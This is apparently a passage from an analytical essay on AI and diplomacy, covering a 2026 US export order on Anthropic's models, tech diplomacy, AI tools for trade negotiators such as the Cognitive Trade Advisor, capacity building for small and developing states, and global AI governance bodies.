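Such a case arose in June 2026 between the US government and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could ensure compliance only by switching the models off for everyone, including American customers.

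Anthropic objected but obeyed within hours. The company said the order did not specify the national security concerns behind it, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made advance government testing of advanced models voluntary.

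The administration blamed Anthropic for the export controls. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cites a senior official who said the company's handling of vulnerabilities in Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

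This episode is strong evidence against the idea that expertise makes a company more powerful than the state it is based in. Anthropic knew far more about its models than most governments could, but that knowledge did not let it keep them running for even a weekend. Bjola and Kornprobst had described Washington as inclined to leave technology companies alone. That may have been fair when they wrote, but the government could change its policy in an afternoon.

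The American government's power has limits too. It could not cut off foreigners without also depriving American businesses of the models, so a long ban would hurt those businesses. It also depends on a small number of companies for the technology it wants to control, and would find it much harder to do their work itself than to order them to stop. The study of more than 500 AI supercomputers found that companies' share of total computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

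### Which states lose power

European governments had no part in the decision, though their citizens and businesses also lost access. The headline of Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) quotes one reaction, "wake-up call". The European Commission warned that Washington should not use its export controls in a discriminatory way, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). By the end of the month, Austria was urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026).

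Austria had invested early in tech diplomacy. Its former tech ambassador Martin Rauchbauer and his colleague Clara Blume described the purpose as building lasting relations with the industry that governments could use "in times of crisis and need". But in June 2026, good relations with Anthropic could not have restored the models, since Anthropic also wanted them back. The decision lay with the Commerce Department in Washington, where ordinary embassies do their work. Hosting Anthropic would address the problem only if it put the company beyond American jurisdiction, and a European office would not do that while the parent company and much of its technology remained American.

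The EU has a different kind of power over technology companies. It can set conditions for doing business with its roughly 450 million inhabitants, and the head of its Silicon Valley office has said that its laws will require companies to make fundamental changes to their business models. These laws govern how a company behaves in Europe, but they cannot make it supply a product against its home government's orders. A country with a small market has even less to bargain with, since a company would lose little by leaving.

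The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Bjola and Kornprobst's. Technology companies have gained power mainly over states that do not host them, and some of what looks like corporate power belongs to the host government. Huawei fits this pattern, since the Chinese government has promoted it as a national champion and a means of projecting power abroad. Host governments do not control everything their companies do. Meta makes its own decisions about what its users see, and these may trouble US officials as much as Danish ones. But a host government that cares enough to intervene has legal powers that a tech ambassador lacks.

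This also changes what a ministry should want from tech diplomacy. Talks with a company can improve safeguards, give officials early warning of new products and let them raise the questions about values that Höne considers important. But talks cannot guarantee supply. A government would need an agreement with Washington for that, or a substitute it can run itself, such as an open-weight model. No one can switch off a copy that a ministry has downloaded to its own computers, although the best open-weight models are Chinese.

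## Small states and developing countries

Germany needs partners in AI because it is short of data and chips. Many poorer countries also lack reliable internet access and trained staff. A very small country may have one official covering a subject that three people handle in neighbouring countries. Höne usually discusses poor and small countries together, but their problems differ. Software that helps an overworked official in Malta, which is small and fairly rich, does not help a village without electricity in Nigeria, which is much poorer and has more than 200 million people.

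### Falling behind and catching up

Höne's 2019 report covers both dangers and opportunities for developing countries. AI may widen the digital divide, concentrate economic power in a few places and eliminate jobs in these countries. Job losses would hurt most where a government hopes to follow South Korea or China, which grew richer by employing millions of people in export factories at low wages. Low wages attract less investment once a machine can do the work. But AI may also let countries skip stages of development, just as many Kenyans bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline.

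Mobile phones spread quickly because one mast replaced thousands of wires. AI cannot bypass missing infrastructure in this way, because people need electricity and a connection to use it. Eugenio Garcia, who works on technology at Brazil's foreign ministry, points out in *Technology for Whom and for What?* (2025) that parts of the Global South still lack both, and that many of the skilled people who could adapt the technology emigrate. His article appeared in the same special issue as Höne's article on technology companies.

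By 2023, Höne was calling the wider gap "a real danger". Figures from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, support her on concentration. Its Technology and Innovation Report 2025 attributes 40% of the world's corporate research spending to 100 companies, most of them American or Chinese. The same two countries hold most of the computing power for AI. These figures describe one moment, so they show that the gap is wide but not that it is growing. They also measure who builds AI but not who benefits from using it.

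According to Digital Watch's *WTO report notes AI's potential benefit to trade if divides are addressed*, the World Trade Organization (WTO) estimates that AI could raise global trade by up to 37% and world GDP by 12–13% by 2040. The WTO expects AI to create opportunities for developing countries but warns that it could also widen inequality between countries. Both could happen, since a poor country may grow faster because of AI and still fall further behind if rich countries gain more. Höne's hope and her fear are therefore compatible, and evidence that AI helps farmers in Ghana would not refute her forecast about the divide.

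### The Cognitive Trade Advisor

The 2019 report bases its case for small delegations partly on the Cognitive Trade Advisor, the IBM system for questions about rules of origin. The Brazilian branch of the International Chamber of Commerce led the project, and UNCTAD joined in April 2018 to help negotiators from less powerful countries.

Trade agreements have become much harder for a small team to read. UNCTAD's *Trade negotiations next frontier artificial intelligence* compares two American agreements. The 1985 agreement with Israel has fewer than 8,000 words, mostly about tariffs and other traditional trade matters, while the 2004 agreement with Singapore has about 70,000 and also covers subjects such as intellectual property, labour rights and the environment. Rules of origin are among the more tedious parts. Suppose a factory in Uruguay sews shirts from imported cloth. One agreement may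 count the shirts as Uruguayan because workers cut and sewed them there, while another may require that the yarn also come from a member country. The shirts get the lower tariff only if they meet the agreement's rule, and a negotiator may have to know how such rules apply to thousands of products.

IBM and the chamber built the prototype on Watson, IBM's AI platform. They used earlier agreements that Canada and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, had each signed with other partners. The International Chamber of Commerce's *ICC launches Artificial Intelligence tool for Trade Negotiations* (2018) gives the agreements' length as "700 hundred pages", which could mean 700 or 70,000. The software sorted the rules of origin into families. A negotiator could then ask an assistant named Adam which rule applied to a product, or look up the standard an agreement used for a whole industry.

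The tool could also analyse what a country had agreed to in the past, which may have been its most useful function for a small team. If Canada had accepted a lenient rule on textiles from one partner, a negotiator who knew this could ask for the same. Unlike a large ministry, which can assign someone to find such precedents, a small one often learns of them too late or not at all.

In eTrade for all's *Deal To Harness International Trade Technology*, Gabriel Petrus, who ran the Brazilian chamber, predicted that the software would choose the best products for each side to offer and indicate "the optimal tariffs". The prototype was less ambitious than this original plan and mainly found and compared rules. The narrower scope was probably wise, because a government has to decide whether it cares more about its farmers, its factories or its consumers before any tariff can be optimal.

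UNCTAD supported its optimism with a test in which 20 lawyers and an AI system looked for risks in five non-disclosure agreements. The system was 94% accurate and took 26 seconds, while the lawyers averaged 85% and 92 minutes. But these agreements are short and similar to one another, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI would analyze a trade treaty, in which one chapter may change the meaning of another.

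The developers presented the tool at the WTO in Geneva on 2 October 2018. Several speakers expected it to help smaller teams, according to Digital Watch's *Shaping an intelligent tech and trade initiative* (2018). Bonapas Onguglo of UNCTAD added that it could preserve the memory of past talks when negotiators moved to other posts. Julia Seiermann, an UNCTAD economist, warned that technology could also worsen existing inequalities, and wanted the tool and its data to be available to everyone. Ana Lizano, representing Costa Rica, wanted such tools to be open to the wider WTO membership.

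Höne attaches the same condition, that such tools should be shared or public. Otherwise, the countries that can pay for the best software will usually be those that already have the largest teams. Members of the Geneva audience asked who owned the data and whether the source code was public, which are the right questions for a government about to rely on the tools' answers. Digital Watch records no replies.

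### What became of the tool

In June 2019, the International Chamber of Commerce's *ICC Brazil wins ICC National Committee Initiative of the Year Award* (2019) announced a prize for the tool. Roberto Azevêdo, then head of the WTO, praised it but said only that it "could provide invaluable support to negotiators", and the announcement names no delegation that had used it. The tool seems to have disappeared from public view after that, with no apparent public record of later use or of a decision to close it.

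Its test case, the trade talks between Canada and Mercosur, also stalled. The last round before the pause was in August 2019. The Rio Times' *Mercosur-Canada Trade Deal Closes Three Chapters in Latest Round* (2026) says the negotiations stalled in 2020, while *Canada and Mercosur resume negotiations on a free trade agreement*, a note by the law firm Gardiner Roberts, dates the pause to 2021. The talks resumed in 2025 and made progress in 2026. By then, an ordinary language model could answer many of the questions IBM had built Adam to handle.

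*Leveraging AI to Enhance Trade Negotiations at the WTO*, a Commonwealth Secretariat paper by Zhuawu (2025), still presents the Cognitive Trade Advisor as an example for developing countries, but relies entirely on sources from 2018. Zhuawu also writes that AI has not yet become part of WTO negotiations. The tool is therefore evidence that people saw the need and could build a prototype, but not that AI has made any trade negotiation fairer.

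Zhuawu gives two reasons why better software may not be enough. Many WTO negotiating documents are restricted, so a model trained on public text will lack information about the current state of the talks. Members also reach much of their agreement in informal meetings, which leave little written record. A country with one delegate misses many of these meetings, and software cannot attend in the delegate's place.

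### Malta's one-person desk

At the launch of Höne's report in January 2019, Andrew-Tony Camilleri, a technical attaché at Malta's mission to the European Union, said Malta's foreign affairs department had one person to examine European Commission proposals, while other countries had two or three, according to Höne and Chivot. He thought AI could act as an equaliser by handling data-heavy analysis, and hoped it would keep a record of negotiations when attachés changed posts.

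Whether AI narrows the gap between small and large teams depends on what the larger teams do with it. If a tool doubles everyone's output, Malta's one official does the work of two and a neighbour's three do the work of six, so the ratio stays the same. Malta catches up only if extra analysis is worth less to teams that already have plenty. This is likely for reading, because faster reading adds little for a team that already reads every proposal, whereas it might let Malta's official read some that would otherwise go unread. It is less likely for persuasion, because three people can still meet more colleagues than one.

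Malta would also remain a buyer of AI, so Stirling's warning about the imbalance between producers and consumers would apply even if its officials used AI very well. He advised governments to identify their comparative advantage and invest there. For Malta, that could mean an application in shipping or tourism, but hardly a model of its own.

Later tools have the same purpose as the Cognitive Trade Advisor. Three German ministries and the development agency GIZ built NegotiateCOP. *Small delegations, big impact*, from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), describes how the tool helps small delegations analyse the many documents in UN climate talks. The tool is useful, but Germany also takes part in those talks, so a delegation that uses it relies on another party's software to select the passages that deserve attention. Höne's premise that technology is not neutral applies here, even if the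 developers have the best intentions.

Climate negotiators from Gambia and Ghana have tried another AI system. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that it cut coordination time by 60%. Sambou Kinteh of Gambia's environment ministry said it felt like having "someone with me in the room". That matters to a person who negotiates alone, but the time saved measures convenience rather than the balance of power, which would have to be judged by what Gambia obtained from the talks.

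Zhuawu describes a small experiment relevant to Höne's condition that tools be shared. Negotiators in a business deal failed to agree in time when neither side had ChatGPT. They finished just before the deadline when one side had it. When both had it, they finished well before the deadline, with a result that benefited both. With only three set-ups, the experiment proves little, but it suggests that a country may gain from its opponent's access to AI as well as its own, at least where both want an agreement. Zhuawu also worries that countries with better AI may press for its use in negotiations because it gives them an advantage.

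### Capacity development

Höne's main practical remedy is capacity development, meaning building the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to take part. At the 2019 launch, she suggested that foreign ministries give all their staff a general understanding of AI, set up a small unit free to experiment with it, and develop indicators of the resources they put into it. Philippe Lorenz, who worked on AI and foreign policy at a German think tank, objected that one small unit would not be enough and that ministries would have to reorganise. A country with only one official covering a subject could not staff even the small unit.

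Höne advises small ministries to draw on businesses and universities. Her CEBRI-Journal interview includes a related idea from science diplomacy, the "boundary spanner", a person or institution that links research with policy. A small state might manage with one such person, who knows which professor to consult before a vote. The advice works less well where the experts have emigrated. It is also risky when the only people who understand a system work for the company that sells it.

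International organisations agree with her that developing countries need capacity-building. In his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, the UN Secretary-General made it one of the main areas and observed that developing countries were largely absent from the leading forums on AI. At an UNCTAD workshop in 2026, Ambassador Kah called capacity "a precondition for meaningful participation" in writing rules, according to UNCTAD's *TrainForTrade hosts workshop on AI and the future of trade governance* (2026). He also wanted to extend "special and differential treatment", the WTO principle that gives developing countries more time and flexibility to meet their obligations, to digital trade and AI. Extra time would help these countries comply with the rules, but they would still need trained people to help write them.

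Training also has limits, since officials who understand AI still cannot obtain chips that their country cannot afford. Höne's case for capacity development is strongest where she can point to practical gains, because it can make a country a better-informed buyer and a more effective negotiator. It does much less to reduce the concentration of economic power.

### A forum for all and an agency with a convention

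In the CEBRI-Journal interview, Höne called for "a global space for discussion on AI that is open to all". She thought that groups of states were shutting others out when they should have been talking to them. She was optimistic that states could agree on general principles, partly because consensus, unlike unanimity, requires only that nobody objects within a set time. She learned this distinction from Geoff Berridge, her professor of diplomacy. Because consensus among almost 200 states favours "the lowest common denominator", she regarded it as a starting point.

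She was more doubtful about the proposed International AI Agency. She asked how it would relate to bodies that already worked on AI, such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, and whether it should cover AI in general or only particular applications, such as those that affect peace and security. She also argued that an agency without binding international law behind it would "remain toothless", and she did not think another advisory body was enough. She proposed that the agency act as the secretariat of a legally binding International AI Convention.

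These demands are hard to meet together. A forum that includes everyone tends to produce weak texts, as Höne says of consensus. Governments that want strict obligations can agree on them more easily in a smaller group, but the countries outside it then have no say. Höne does not say whether openness or binding force should come first, and governments have since had to choose between them.

### What governments agreed to

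In September 2024, as Höne had expected, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The adoption illustrated Berridge's point about consensus. Russia tried to amend the pact at the last moment. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African states, moved that the General Assembly take no action on the amendment. The Assembly voted for the motion, then adopted the pact without a vote. Garcia writes that developing countries took an active part in every stage of the compact's negotiation. As a Brazilian diplomat, he has an interest in saying so, but the African states' motion fits his account.

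The compact is open to all UN members but is not binding. It called for two new bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 expert members, whom the Assembly approved in February 2026 over American objections. They summarise research for governments and, under their mandate, are to avoid prescribing policy. The panel is therefore weaker than even the kind of advisory body Höne thought insufficient, though a country without its own AI researchers may value a reliable summary more than the United States does.

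The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, comes closest to the forum she wanted. The Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, with governments, companies and civil society taking part. Its openness is a real change, since UNCTAD's 2025 technology report counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. The Dialogue ends their formal exclusion, but countries with only one official covering the subject still have to find someone to attend.

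The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, chose binding law and opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention obliges the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. Because it does not cover national defence and leaves governments considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, it only partly meets Höne's standard, even on binding force.

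The convention does worse on openness. Eleven countries from outside the organisation helped to draft it, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Uruguay, but none were from Africa. Countries that took no part can join only by invitation, after the convention has taken effect. Garcia objects to such arrangements generally, arguing that agreements among like-minded countries rarely become global if they ignore what other countries need, and that states may reject rules they did not help negotiate. A country such as Kenya could accept every principle in the convention and still resent having to wait for an invitation.

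Neither approach has produced what Höne described, an agency with universal membership and a treaty to administer. The UN's panel and periodic meeting at least avoid some of the duplication she feared, because they take over little of what UNESCO or the International Telecommunication Union already does.

### Garcia's view from the Global South

Garcia shares Höne's premise that technology is not neutral and her concern about the digital divide. But while Höne mostly asks how lagging countries can avoid falling further behind, Garcia starts by asking what they want technology for. He answers that it should help to end poverty and fit local languages and conditions. He also stresses what these countries already contribute, including data, raw materials and the underpaid work of people who label examples for AI systems. On this view, developing countries are already part of the AI economy and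 have grounds to demand better terms.

Garcia is also more critical of tech diplomacy. Denmark began it to bring European ideas of human rights and democracy to American companies, and in Silicon Valley it became partly a project of like-minded countries worried about authoritarian governments. Garcia thinks this framing makes things harder for developing countries. Many governments in Africa and South-East Asia, for example, have bought affordable 5G equipment from China, and they risk American sanctions or losing access to American technology if they move too close to Beijing. Höne advises intensifying talks with technology companies, but this does little to help such a government choose between China and the United States.

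Besides training, he suggests cloud services or supercomputers under multilateral control, which researchers from developing countries could use. This would directly address the shortage of computing power, but it faces the same obstacles as Höne's similar proposal to follow the example of CERN.

Garcia's advice to foreign ministries suits Brazil better than Malta or Gambia. He recommends a tech envoy, a core team of specialists at headquarters, others in important postings abroad, and a written strategy. The Heinrich Böll Foundation explainer on tech diplomacy cites a 2022 estimate that one Chinese ministry had about 140 tech diplomats in more than 50 countries. Garcia does advise developing countries to be realistic, begin with small projects, and coordinate their policies by region. For the smallest states, regional coordination is probably the most useful part of his plan. In 2024, under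 Brazil's presidency, the African Union took part in the G20 as a full member for the first time. This gave its 55 member states a joint seat in AI discussions that few of them could have entered alone.
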